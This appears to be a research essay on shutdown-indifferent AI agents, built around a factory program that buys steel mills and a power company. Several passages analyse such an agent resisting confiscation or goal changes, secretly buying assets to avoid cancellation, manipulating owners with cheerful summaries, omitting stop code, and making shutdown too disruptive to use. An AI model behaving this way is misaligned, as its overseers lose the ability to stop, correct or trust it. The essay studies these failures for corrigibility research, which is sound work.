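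That result depends on the assumption that confrontation brings only safety. Saklakov's description of confrontation includes seizing resources, but in the model the reward is 1 per step before and after. Suppose confrontation carries a penalty of 10 and raises the reward to 1 + g per step. An indifferent agent with γ = 0.99 then confronts if 99g is more than 11, so an increase of just over 11% is enough. It would prefer to seize the resources without removing the risk of shutdown if that reduced the penalty. Saklakov also assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that p doesn't depend on what the agent does. The model therefore shows how indifference removes the agent's need for power as protection against shutdown, but not how it also stops the threat of shutdown from deterring the agent.

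Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, includes both. Clark argues that the possibility of human intervention reduces the expected value of almost any goal by the probability of intervention times the expected loss when it happens. An agent can accept this or try to reduce it by making itself indispensable, influencing people or removing them. Compared with accepting it, a response gains

(chance of success × loss avoided) − cost − (chance of provoking people × extra loss)

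For an agent that seeks resources to fend off intervention, the first term is their protective value and the last is the deterrent. If the correction term ensures that the agent loses no utility when the button is pressed, both terms are zero, leaving only the utility it gives up to acquire the resources. Clark's claim applies only when the expected loss from intervention is positive, so it doesn't cover an indifferent agent. Another deterrent in Clark's analysis still applies, because an agent that removed people would lose the electricity, hardware and maintenance they supply.

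Clark also substantially restricts the claim by limiting it to agents that see no corrective value in human intervention. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a press of the off switch that is unrelated to the action's value, like a lightning strike, is a pure expected loss to the robot. If the person is less likely to press when the action is better, presses tend to stop bad actions, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. Thorstad similarly argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about the result may want to comply. An ordinary agent that was unsure about buying the steel mills might therefore value its owners' ability to stop it. Indifference removes this benefit as well as the drawback of being stopped, since the agent plans only for the case in which nobody objects.

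Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, questions Saklakov's fixed values of p and C. An agent could cooperate with people while it built its own industry in space, and the risk of shutdown would fall as it depended less on Earth. Early conflict would set the agent back because it would provoke countermeasures while the agent still needed parts and factories on Earth. The argument is qualitative, but it covers both effects in an ordinary agent, since independent industry protects the agent from shutdown and fear of interruption keeps it peaceful in the meantime. An indifferent agent would build in space only if doing so served its goal in some other way, and the risk of shutdown would not make it delay conflict.

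Damage to its supply chains would still matter to the program, because it would reduce what the program could achieve even if nobody pressed the button. People can therefore deter an indifferent agent with penalties other than shutdown. Suppose the factory's owners will cut off some of the program's suppliers if it takes the resources, which lowers the value of that plan from 10 to 5 when nobody presses the button. Acting modestly is then the better choice, because its value is 6. The penalty has to apply while the program is still running, because the correction term would cancel out a penalty that the owners imposed only when they also shut the program down.

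## Can people still shut down an indifferent agent that has acquired resources?

An agent with the correction term won't use resources to disable its shutdown button, and for the same reason it won't use any to keep the button working. If the factory program notices that the wire to its button has corroded, it won't warn its owners, because a warning would take time it could use to schedule the machines and would gain it nothing if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and to preserve people's ability to shut it down as it changes and builds new systems. Thorstad leaves these requirements out of his version of the shutdown problem. They become more important when an agent acquires resources, because it then controls more machines and has more influence over whatever makes the button work.

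### Machines that ignore the button

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a construction project in which the agent is about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could design the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but this would take time and computing power.

Their Theorem 6 compares two actions the agent could take first. One has a higher expected normal utility, by ε, if nobody presses the button. The other has a higher expected shutdown utility, by δ, if somebody does. The agent chooses the action with the higher normal utility, however small ε is and however large δ is.

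Suppose the factory program has bought the steel mills and has to write their control software. Writing code that stops the mills when somebody presses the button would take the program as long as making ten brackets. Shutdown utility is 10 if everything stops and −1,000 if the mills keep running with nobody in charge.

| | Include the stop code | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Expected U_N without a press (thousand brackets) | 99.99 | 100 |
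| Expected U_S after a press | 10 | −1,000 |
| Correction term, f | 89.99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99.99 | 100 |

The program leaves out the code to make ten more brackets. A larger penalty in U_S wouldn't help, because the correction term would rise by the same amount.

Once somebody presses the button, the program maximises U_S and tries to stop the mills. It might phone the workers and ask them to turn off the furnaces. But it chose the software earlier, when only U_N affected its decision, so there may be no good way to stop the machines.

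Soares and colleagues think this will be harder to fix than managing the news, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also see a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that gave up ten brackets to include the stop code would no longer be maximising U_N before a press, so the designers would have to decide how much it should give up. The designers can't just tell it to preserve shutdown above all else, since it might then use valuable resources to repeatedly check that it could still shut down, which would give it a new reason to acquire resources.

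Theorem 6 helps people when obeying takes less effort than disobeying. If the mills' machines arrive with stop code installed, removing it takes effort, so the program leaves it in place. Thornley makes a similar argument about agents that build other agents. The easiest way for an agent to build another is to copy itself, and the copy would have the same attitude to shutdown. This is less reassuring for the mills, which need simple controllers more than copies of the factory's manager. A copy also has to receive the button's signal before it can obey.

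### Losing the button by accident

The program bought the local power company to get cheap electricity. It did not value the protection from shutdown that this gave it, but the program's owners could no longer cut off its electricity.

Thornley describes an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because the site is convenient. He proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This should work for the choice of a building site, but it is less reliable for acquisitions, because electricity and communications are useful for most goals and people would also use them to stop a machine. An agent could buy both for ordinary commercial reasons and, in doing so, block several shutdown methods at once.

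Acquiring resources can also make a working shutdown button too harmful to press. Carey and Everitt point out that it may be dangerous to switch off a system that runs an electricity network. Suppose the program has bought the company that supplies a town's power. Letting the program continue leaves the townspeople 5 units worse off than some neutral level, while shutting it down suddenly leaves them 20 units worse off because the hospital loses power. People who understand the situation perfectly will let the program run, although they could have shut it down without harming anyone before it bought the company.

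Carey and Everitt write that a system that shuts down would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to its users. This is hard to specify for a system with many assets. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent should dismantle everything it has started building, which might require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. With each new acquisition, the designers have another case to cover when they write U_S.

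### When does indifference keep people in control?

Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** The agent, along with any other agents it has created, is certain to shut down if a person asks.
- **Vigilance:** The agent's behaviour ensures that the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting it continue has a lower expected utility for them than shutting it down.
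- **Caution:** The expected utility for people if the agent shuts down is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

They prove that people can expect at least neutral utility from any agent that meets all three conditions. The third rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable, as the program did with the town's electricity.

The weak form of the definition requires obedience only in situations that actually arise. Software that would ignore a request made at night satisfies the weak form if nobody ever makes one at night, but it fails the full definition.

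Proposition 16 gives four conditions under which utility indifference produces an agent that is at least weakly shutdown instructable, provided that U_S includes a large enough penalty for failing to shut down. An agent that acquires resources could cause any of these four conditions to fail.

| Condition | How an acquisition could break it |
|---|---|
| Every first action that is best for the normal goal, assuming no request to shut down, keeps people vigilant | The program's finances become too complicated for its owners to follow |
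| After any such action, the agent can still obey the requests that arise | The mills run on software that ignores the button |
| A request and its absence both remain possible, whatever the agent does | Nobody is left in a position to make a request |
| Shutdown leaves people at or above the neutral level on average, whatever the agent does | A town depends on the program for electricity |

Indifference gives the agent no reason to make these conditions true, so they must already hold because of its situation and available options. The proposition is therefore most useful as a checklist for designers, who would need to repeat it after each large purchase.

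An example in Carey and Everitt's appendix shows what can happen when the first condition fails. In the example, a person is equally likely to want a system to continue or to shut down. If the system leaves the person alone, they ask for what they want. If it manipulates them and they want shutdown, they fail to ask for it half the time. The system's normal goal rewards it for staying on and, by a small amount, for the manipulation itself.

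The indifferent agent obeys every request it receives, but it manipulates the person because that gives it more reward when no request comes. As a result, it keeps running against the person's wishes in one case out of four. If continuing is worth 1 to a person who wants it and −3 to one who doesn't, the average is ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = −¼, which matches Carey and Everitt's result and is worse than the 0 from shutting down every time.

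The agent manipulates the person only to get the small reward, not to avoid shutdown. Similarly, the factory program might send its owners cheerful summaries to get larger budgets, and the owners might then miss the signs that they should press the button.

Even full shutdown instructability allows some kinds of resource acquisition. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because, to them, the benefit of the cure outweighs the harm of the manipulation.

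### Interventions other than shutdown

The correction term compensates the agent only for a press of the button. If people interfere in some other way and leave the agent running, it bears the full loss. Suppose the mills make the year worth 10 units of utility to the program, but its owners have a 50% chance of confiscating the mills, which would reduce the value to 6. The expected value is 8. If the program can prevent confiscation by giving up 1 unit, it will do so, because 9 is more than 8.

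The theorems predict resistance for most goals if resisting leaves enough options open. In the earlier example, three of the program's four outcomes needed the mills. If losing the mills leaves it with only the modest outcome, resisting confiscation is better under 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes, the same number that favoured buying the mills. If resistance uses up the money needed for one of the other three outcomes, that number falls to 16. If resistance uses up nothing, but giving way earns the suppliers' goodwill and so makes two further outcomes possible, each choice leaves three outcomes and the rankings split evenly. Tarsney draws a related general conclusion, that the usefulness of power may predict little because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

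People might instead cut an agent off from its machines but leave it running. Turner and colleagues remark that a physically restrained person has little power because most goals are harder to pursue under restraint. If the agent would stay in the same isolated state forever, Corollary 6.14 applies to that state, and avoiding it is better for most average-reward goals when enough alternatives are available. The agent would therefore tend to resist isolation, even though it wouldn't resist being switched off.

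Suppose instead that the owners block a purchase in advance, but the program could still buy through another company. Proposition 6.9 favours this workaround only if its usual conditions hold. The workaround must leave open a match for every future available after accepting the block, and the program must be unable to delay the choice.

Changing the agent's goal is different because the agent may keep all its resources. Soares and colleagues explain that an agent judges such a change by its present goal, so it usually has a reason to prevent the change, and perhaps to make its programmers believe it already has the goal they intended. TurnTrout's example also suggested that most goals give an agent a reason to prevent the change. Armstrong's extension of indifference to goal changes can remove this incentive, but a correction that covers only shutdown does not.

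Designers could try to add a correction for every kind of interference, but it is hard to say where they should stop. An agent that received compensation whenever a rival outbid it would plan as if it would win every auction, and would probably run the factory badly.

A simpler approach is for the owners to press the button before they confiscate the mills or change the goal. If they always do this, confiscation never happens unless the button has been pressed, so the program has no reason to guard against it. But then confiscation, like any penalty that comes only with shutdown, no longer deters the program from buying mills.

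### Would the agent hide what it is doing?

A reader raised a similar worry with Thornley about his own design. An agent that doesn't mind being shut down might still send a drone to kill someone standing where it wanted to build a paperclip factory. If other people might destroy the drone, the agent could have a reason to build it in secret.

Thornley agreed that his agent would build the drone if that served its goal best, but thought it unlikely that the agent would keep the drone secret. Secrecy would help the agent only if people who saw the drone would fight it without shutting down the agent. He thought they would probably just shut down the agent, which wouldn't resist.

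The same reasoning applies to an agent with the correction term, but a high probability of shutdown isn't enough to remove its incentive to act secretly. Suppose buying the mills openly is worth 10 if the owners do nothing and 6 if they cancel the purchase. Buying them secretly always succeeds but reduces utility by 1, so it is worth 9. If the owners see an open purchase, they have a 90% chance of pressing the button, an 8% chance of canceling the purchase but leaving the program running, and a 2% chance of doing nothing.

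The program considers only the last two possibilities, in which nobody presses the button. The chance of cancellation is then 80%, so buying openly is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, and the program buys the mills secretly instead. If the owners never cancelled a purchase without also pressing the button, buying openly would be worth 10 and the program would gain nothing by hiding the purchase.

Thornley's reply therefore depends on people being willing to use the button instead of a milder measure. A firm that finds an unauthorised order might well cancel it and keep its factory running. People would have even more reason to leave the program on if a town depended on it for electricity. An agent that makes its own shutdown more disruptive can lead people to oppose it in other ways, which would give it a reason to hide.

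### Noticing in time

Even so, a button that the agent leaves alone can be very valuable. Suppose the program buys one mill a month, and each month its owners have an even chance of noticing and pressing the button. The chance that they still haven't pressed it after four months is 1 in 16. An ordinary agent might have disabled the button before it bought the first mill.

Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance protect people whose values change. If these people remain as vigilant as before, they can expect an agent that meets these two conditions to do at least as well by their new values as it would by shutting down. An agent that correctly guessed what they wanted but ignored their instructions wouldn't give them this guarantee.

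Carey and Everitt suggest several ways to help people stay vigilant, including AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and agents trained to explain its consequences. To make agents cautious, they suggest methods that favour small or reversible effects. One of these, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve other goals, which could discourage it from buying the mills. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because their definition requires certainty that people will be vigilant. Designers also can't enforce vigilance and caution directly without knowing what people really value, and if they knew that, they would have much less need for a shutdown button.

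How much time people have also depends on whether the agent's gains come at their expense. Turner and colleagues leave open when seeking POWER disempowers others, but they cite experiments on empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what they later observe. Agents behaved as adversaries when they minimised a human player's empowerment and were helpful when they maximised it. But those agents were directly optimising the player's empowerment, so we can't infer from the results what happens when an agent seeks POWER for itself.

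Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this more directly with two simulated agents on a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. *Summary of the sequence*, an overview of the project, reports that agents with unrelated final goals tended to compete unless the researchers made an active effort to align those goals. Neither agent had to fear shutdown for them to compete. However, these are small artificial worlds, and the researchers regard their set-up as a useful model of the limiting case but not of the transition towards it.

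## Does the answer depend on how indifference is built?

The correction term rewards the factory program even for steel mills it never gets to use. Other designs for indifference equalize other quantities, and some treat an unused mill differently. None removes the general reason to acquire resources, but a few let designers discourage particular kinds of purchase.

### Compensation on arrival

One simple variant compensates the agent at the point where people can shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines this in a game with "button states", the only states in which a person can order a shutdown. The agent always obeys the order and receives the reward that, in that state, it would have expected from continuing.

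A risky action in the game brings the person either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one brings 1. The agent's reward function has a one in ten chance of containing a sign error, which makes the agent value the −50 outcome at 54. An agent with this error takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The −50 outcome then happens in 5% of games and lowers the person's expected reward by 2.5, which is more than the other outcomes can make up. If the agent has to pass through a button state first, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down an agent that ignores the request. The person's expected reward is then 0.9.

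Suppose there is also a route around the button state. If taking it loses the agent a trivial amount, the agent goes through the button state and accepts shutdown. If taking it gains the agent a trivial amount, the agent takes the detour and the person's expected reward is negative again. This happens because the compensation makes the agent indifferent between shutdown and continuing only once it has reached the button state, so it can still prefer to avoid that state.

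This design gives the factory program the same reason to buy the mills as the correction term does, because the mills raise the value of continuing and so raise the compensation. The option count therefore still applies. Some purchases may also let the program avoid the button. If the owners can press it only during a monthly inspection that stops the machines for a day, an uninspected second factory is worth more to the program than an identical inspected one because it loses no production, and the owners never get a chance to press the button there.

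The paper also considers giving the agent as much reward for shutdown as it would have got by avoiding shutdown altogether. That would leave the agent exactly indifferent, so its choice would often be undefined. The person could break the ties, but the agent would then defer to the person whenever its actions affected the probability of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

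### Rewards that depend on what would have happened

Armstrong and O'Rourke try making the agent's reward depend on an event it can't influence. In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at the door of a concert venue and later serve drinks. It gets a reward for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everybody, including teenagers.

Their first remedy, the policy counterfactual, replaces "does the customer have a wristband?" with "would the customer have one if the robot had checked everybody's ID?" The robot only has to estimate how these checks would have turned out, so it doesn't have to annoy customers by carrying them out. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

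For the factory program, the equivalent question is whether the owners would have pressed the button if the program had followed a default policy, such as running the factory and buying nothing. The program can't change the answer by buying mills, but neither can anything the owners do because of the mills. So if they would have left the button alone under the default policy, the program still pursues its normal goal even after they press it. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is unsuitable when people need actual control over the agent.

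Their second remedy, the causal counterfactual, keeps that control by using two extra events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the real ones. Suppose the owners install a sealed device. In 1% of cases it sends a stop signal regardless of what anyone does, in another 1% it blocks every stop signal, and otherwise it leaves the decision to the owners. The agent can't distinguish the device's stop signal from theirs. The agent gets shutdown utility (U_S) in the first case, normal utility (U_N) in the second, and nothing in the remaining 98%.

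If a stop signal arrives, the program can rule out the second case, so it maximises U_S and shuts down. Before then, it gives equal weight to both utilities. In the earlier example, if nobody pressed the button, acting modestly was worth 6 and taking resources was worth 10. If an orderly shutdown is worth 2 after either plan, the totals are 0.01 × (6 + 2) = 0.08 and 0.01 × (10 + 2) = 0.12, so the program takes the resources. The owners' likely anger doesn't change this choice, because it affects only the 98% of cases that the reward leaves out.

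Unlike the correction term, this design makes the program's earlier choices depend on how well a shutdown would go. If taking the resources would make shutdown so disruptive that it was worth −3, taking them would be worth only 0.07 and the program would act modestly. The option count still applies to the U_N part of the reward, but any gain there has to outweigh the damage to U_S. The definition also requires each event to be statistically independent of the reward it switches on, and shutdown fits this condition poorly. The program makes fewer brackets whenever it stops, so its normal utility is not independent of the event that prevents stopping.

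### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, 2016) is about agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or get a larger reward for bringing boxes in from outside. Because it often rains, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors on half of its trips. The robot may learn from this to stay inside, even though its operators would prefer it to fetch the boxes.

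An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best without interruptions. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, already has this property under suitable conditions. It updates its estimates using the value of the best available next action, even if a person is about to override the agent. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action that actually follows, so it needs a small change.

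This makes the agent learn the same thing with or without interruptions, and gives it no compensating reward for shutdown. The effect on resources is similar. If the owners interrupt the program every time it starts to buy a mill, it doesn't learn that buying mills is a bad idea. The policy it eventually learns is optimal for an MDP without interruptions, so the power-seeking theorems apply to that policy directly if their other conditions hold. However, the interruptions in this work are temporary and the agent goes on learning afterwards, which is a different problem from that of an agent that foresees a permanent shutdown and plans around it.

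### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) describes a version of the correction term for agents that act over many steps, and tests it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car is always worth 1. A petrol car is worth 2 until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. The agent can also build one fewer car and lobby to hasten or delay the button press. Without a correction it lobbies for delay, and with Holtman's correction it doesn't lobby.

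The correction is worked out at the moment of the press:

correction = value of continuing with the normal goal − value of pursuing the shutdown goal

Both values start from the agent's actual situation. Soares and colleagues' correction instead starts before the agent's last action and compares the cases with and without a press. Holtman points out that their formula is undefined if the agent is certain that a press is coming, as the agent often is in the simulation.

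The change also stops the agent from overvaluing gambles when a loss makes a button press more likely. In one simulation, the agent can take a gamble that doubles its output if it wins and leaves it with nothing if it loses, and an arm presses the button after a loss. An agent with the older correction gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%. Holtman's agent never gambles below 50%, because after a loss it is compensated only with what an agent that had lost could expect. In the earlier example where the owners pressed mostly after failed acquisitions, the agent with the older correction valued a gamble at 14.5 when its average value was 10. Holtman's agent would value it at 10, however the owners behaved.

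This removes one reason to make risky acquisitions, but it also makes the option count easier to apply, because Holtman's agent keeps the original odds of a press instead of ruling one out. In the steel-price example, buying would again be better for half the versions of the goal and refusing would be better for the other half.

In the simulations, the agent can also stop production at one step to upgrade the assembly line, which then builds 20 petrol cars at a time. It upgrades the line even at step six, although it knows that people will press the button at the end of that step and that it will never use the new line. Holtman describes the correction as creating a virtual universe in which the agent does use it. This is the clearest example in the literature of an indifferent agent acquiring something useful for its goal while knowing that shutdown is imminent.

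The same agent neglects equipment it will need only after the button is pressed. It refuses to give up a single car at step three to prevent a fault that will stop electric-car production at step ten. Holtman's remedy is to subtract 10,000 from the normal reward whenever the value of pursuing the shutdown goal would fall below a set level. With this penalty, the agent prevents the fault. It also makes its second petrol-car line stoppable, whereas before it was indifferent between a stoppable line and an unstoppable one. The penalty does not similarly protect against an unstoppable line that makes only engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars.

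A penalty of this kind would discourage some acquisitions. For example, if the factory program's shutdown goal covered the town's hospital, buying the power company could make a safe shutdown impossible and so incur the penalty. But the penalty wouldn't discourage the program from buying mills that are easy to stop. It could even give the program a reason to acquire more resources, if it needed them to keep the shutdown value above the required level.

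Another option in the simulations is to give the agent only 90% of the correction. The agent then avoids building an unstoppable line because it cares slightly about what happens after the press, but it also begins to lobby a little. In principle, partial compensation could restore some of shutdown's deterrent effect. The earlier choice was between acting modestly, with a 5% chance of a press, and taking resources, with a 60% chance. If an orderly shutdown is worth 2, the designers would have to cut the correction to about 13% before acting modestly became better than taking the resources. But once the correction falls below about 79%, the agent's best plan is to take the resources and disable the button, which is worth 9, so it would start resisting shutdown long before the threat of shutdown could restrain it.

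Holtman also found that the correction can itself give the agent an incentive for sabotage. If a machine could detect which goal the agent was pursuing, the agent would build one that sabotages electric production under the shutdown goal. The sabotage would lower the value that the formula subtracts, which would make the correction larger. A revised formula removes this incentive by calculating both values as if the agent had the same stored goal in each case.

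### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley proposes giving the agent Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), rather than trying to make shutdown and continuing equally good. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent prefers some eight-day lives to others, and some twenty-day lives to others, but has no preference between any eight-day life and any twenty-day life. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random between the two.

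Thornley argues that this wouldn't make the agent decide at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never chooses between definite lengths. Resisting might make an eight-day life very unlikely and allowing shutdown might make it very likely, but each length is possible after either choice. The agent can therefore compare the two choices one length at a time. Thornley also assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between options when it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes five flavours of ice cream and has no preference among them wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks the flavour. From these premises he derives Neutrality, the principle that the agent takes one choice over another if it is at least as good at every possible length and better at some length.

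Neutrality alone doesn't settle whether an agent should invest. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if the agent is shut down before the next step, and waiting is better if it isn't. Further assumptions about consistent choice lead to Neutrality+, under which the agent adds up each choice's expected utility at every possible lifespan and ignores how likely each lifespan is. Taking the $1 scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits.

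The sum depends on how utility in a short life compares with utility in a long one. Designers can set this comparison during training by making the agent indifferent between particular gambles. Thornley notes that if a dollar in one life counts as much as 50 cents in another, the agent acts as if the first life were half as likely. Designers can therefore choose any probability distribution over lengths for the agent to act on, but the agent's own actions can't change that distribution.

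POST differs most from the correction term in how it treats resources in cases like the following. Suppose the factory earns 10 a day, but if the program buys a mill, it earns nothing for five days and then 20 a day.

| | Shutdown after 8 days | Shutdown after 20 days | Total, equal weights | Total, short life weighted six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the mill | 80 | 200 | 280 | 680 |
| Buy the mill | 60 | 300 | 360 | 660 |

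If the short and long lives have equal weight, the program buys the mill even when an eight-day life is almost certain. If the short life has more than five times the weight of the long one, the program doesn't buy it. The correction term would credit an agent shut down on day eight with brackets that the mill might have helped to make later. POST gives no such credit, so an eight-day life in which the mill has barely begun to help ranks low among eight-day lives.

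The argument from counting options weakens similarly. The four outcomes with values 40, 30, 20 and 10 are now the outcomes of a long life, and as before, one is open to the program if it refuses the mills and three if it buys them. In a short life the mills haven't had time to pay off, so each choice leads to only one outcome, with a value of 5 for one choice and 0 for the other. The long-life values can be assigned in 24 ways and the short-life values in 2, which makes 24 × 2 = 48 versions of the goal. The last column below counts only the 24 versions in which refusing is better in a short life, as it would be for most goals that need cash immediately.

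| Weight of the short life | Refuse or buy, all 48 versions | Refuse or buy, 24 versions with an early loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 or 36 | 6 or 18 |
| 5 | 18 or 30 | 18 or 6 |
| 20 | 24 or 24 | 24 or 0 |

Whatever the weights, at least as many of the 48 versions favour buying as refusing, because swapping the outcomes at both lengths turns any version that favours refusing into one that favours buying. But the three-to-one ratio is no longer guaranteed. If the designers know that the goal makes buying worse than refusing in a short life, more of the remaining versions can favour refusing than buying.

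Weighting short lives heavily discourages useful investments along with unwanted ones, and it doesn't discourage acquisitions that benefit the agent immediately. In Thornley's earlier example, the agent does better by stealing whether its life is short or long, so no choice of weights changes its decision. Retraining the agent to dislike theft would change the decision, but it would also change the agent's normal goal, so the new aversion would be preventing the theft rather than POST.

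Thornley objects that the designs by Armstrong and Holtman give agents no reason to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. That is a fair criticism of the correction on its own, but Holtman's penalty for failing to keep shutdown workable was meant to give agents one.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ mainly in what could make the factory program leave useful resources alone, if its normal goal doesn't already discourage taking them.

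| Design | What it makes equal or leaves out | Does the option count apply? | What could discourage a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation on arrival | Shutdown and continuing, judged from the button state | Yes | Nothing in the design |
| Policy counterfactual | Leaves out how the owners react to the agent's actual behaviour | Yes | Nothing in the design |
| Causal counterfactual | Leaves out presses that the agent could influence | Yes, for the U_N part | Harm to an orderly shutdown |
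| Safe interruptibility | The policies learned with and without interruptions | Yes, once learning is complete | Nothing in the design |
| Holtman's correction with a penalty | Shutdown and continuing, judged at the moment of the press | Yes, using the original odds | Making shutdown fall below the required level |
| POST with Neutrality+ | Leaves out the probability of each length of life | Only if the options match at every length | Losses in short lives, if these have enough weight |

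### Why indifferent agents accept bad bets

A short proof shows that no design can combine indifference with good judgement about every gamble, because two reasonable conditions conflict. The condition on indifference is that the agent prefers one plan to another if the first is better both when somebody presses the button and when nobody does. The condition on gambles is that, if two plans carry the same probability of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.

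Suppose the factory program can either calm its owners, which gives a 10% chance that they press the button, or alarm them, which gives a 90% chance. It can also bet on whether they will press it. Betting on the likelier outcome has a fee of 0.1, and the other bet is free. The payoffs below are in normal utility.

| Plan | If pressed | If not pressed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm the owners, bet on a press | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
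| Calm the owners, bet against a press | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Alarm the owners, bet against a press | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Alarm the owners, bet on a press | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

If the program calms the owners, the condition on bets requires it to bet against a press. But alarming them and making the same bet is better by 0.1 whether or not they press, so the indifference condition favours that plan. If the program alarms them, the condition on bets requires it to bet on a press. Calming them and betting on a press is again better by 0.1 in both cases, but if the program calms them it should bet against a press, so its preferences are circular. The same problem can arise for any utility function that gives different values to at least two outcomes.

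A program with the correction term violates the condition on bets. It ranks these plans by their value if nobody presses the button, so it alarms its owners and then bets that they won't press it. Thornley's Neutrality is a form of the indifference condition, so his agents must violate the condition on bets too. If the two cases had equal weight, an agent that had calmed its owners would bet on a press, because the two payoffs add up to 1.0 instead of 0.8.

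Borrowing money to acquire resources can be a bet of this kind. Suppose a loan would let the program make one extra bracket if nobody presses the button, but the lenders would destroy a million brackets if somebody does. An agent with the correction term takes the loan no matter how likely a press is. A Neutrality+ agent gives the loss of the million brackets whatever weight the designers assigned to that length of life, as long as its goal covers what the lenders do after shutdown. Such an agent is therefore less likely to fund its purchases in ways that put other people at risk.

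It isn't clear that designers should want the full condition on bets. They might not want an agent to make any contingency plans for its own shutdown. The condition also doesn't depend on why a press is likely or unlikely. If the program could avoid a press either by getting its owners' consent to buy the mills or by manipulating the owners so that they would never object, the condition would favour whichever plan made more brackets.

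### Do designers need incomplete preferences?

A related argument is that the behaviour designers want can't come from an ordinary ranking of outcomes. The factory program should give something up to get a better year with the mills instead of a worse year without them. But it should give up nothing to swap either year for shutdown, or shutdown for either year. If shutdown were exactly as good as each year, the two years would have to be equally good, which they are not. The program's preferences therefore have to be incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor ranks them as equally good.

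Thornley compares this to choosing between ice creams. Someone might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but have no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. POST gives an agent many such gaps in its preferences, and they are wider than a person's because no improvement, however large, makes a life of one length preferable to a life of another.

The argument doesn't apply to the correction term, because the term gives shutdown a different value after each history. This allows the preferences to be complete, but it also gives the program full credit for mills it never uses. Leaving the preferences incomplete avoids that credit.

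However, the gap may not last. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of a good year, a 40% chance of a poor one and a 50% chance of shutdown. It could arrange in advance for the button to be pressed in some of the cases that would have led to a poor year, and not pressed in an equal number that would have led to shutdown but where a good year is possible. Its chances could then be 40% for a good year, 10% for a poor one and still 50% for shutdown. The agent prefers this, but the button no longer does what its owners want.

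Thornley's point that interfering with the button takes resources applies here too. He expects the agent to choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice. How much the need for resources deters the agent depends on what it already owns. A program with no spare machines would have to build something to interfere with the button, while one that had bought the mills and the power company for ordinary commercial reasons might need only to change a few instructions.

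## Does a result about most goals predict what one indifferent agent will do?

The counts in the earlier examples cover many versions of a goal, but the factory's owners have one program with one goal. If its normal goal ranks the modest outcome first, it refuses the steel mills, even though 18 of the 24 versions would lead it to buy them. Thorstad raises this objection separately from his complaint about premise shifting, and calls talk of swapped goals "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

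### The goals an agent might have had

In Thorstad's example, an agent values shutdown at 3, each of the left room's two inner states at 2, each of the right room's two inner states at 1, and everything else at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the values of shutdown and one of the right room's inner states makes the agent go right instead. There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight values, and for an agent that maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly best in only 321 of them (about 19%), but the original arrangement is one of those 321.

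Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to get a prediction from such a count is to say that the agent was lucky. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements, so if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

He replies with an example about himself, in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, the same proportion as for the mills. Adding these crimes to the list barely raises the chance that he would commit one.

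This is a good reason not to read 18 out of 24 as a probability. But the analogy with the mills is weaker, because Thorstad's upbringing directly discouraged robbery, whereas designers who never thought about steel mills would have put nothing in the goal to discourage buying them. If the goal is to make brackets and the mills would increase output by more than they cost, we can predict the purchase from that goal alone, without counting any others.

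### Designers can leave the majority

Indifference to shutdown supports Thorstad's side of the argument. If the values of shutdown and of continuing were drawn independently from a continuous range, the probability that they would be exactly equal is zero. Yet designers can make them equal with a short formula. A goal can therefore be rare among all possible goals and still be easy to write down.

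Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so on their own they show at most that designers should use some judgement. Choosing a good goal may also be difficult, but showing that requires a separate argument.

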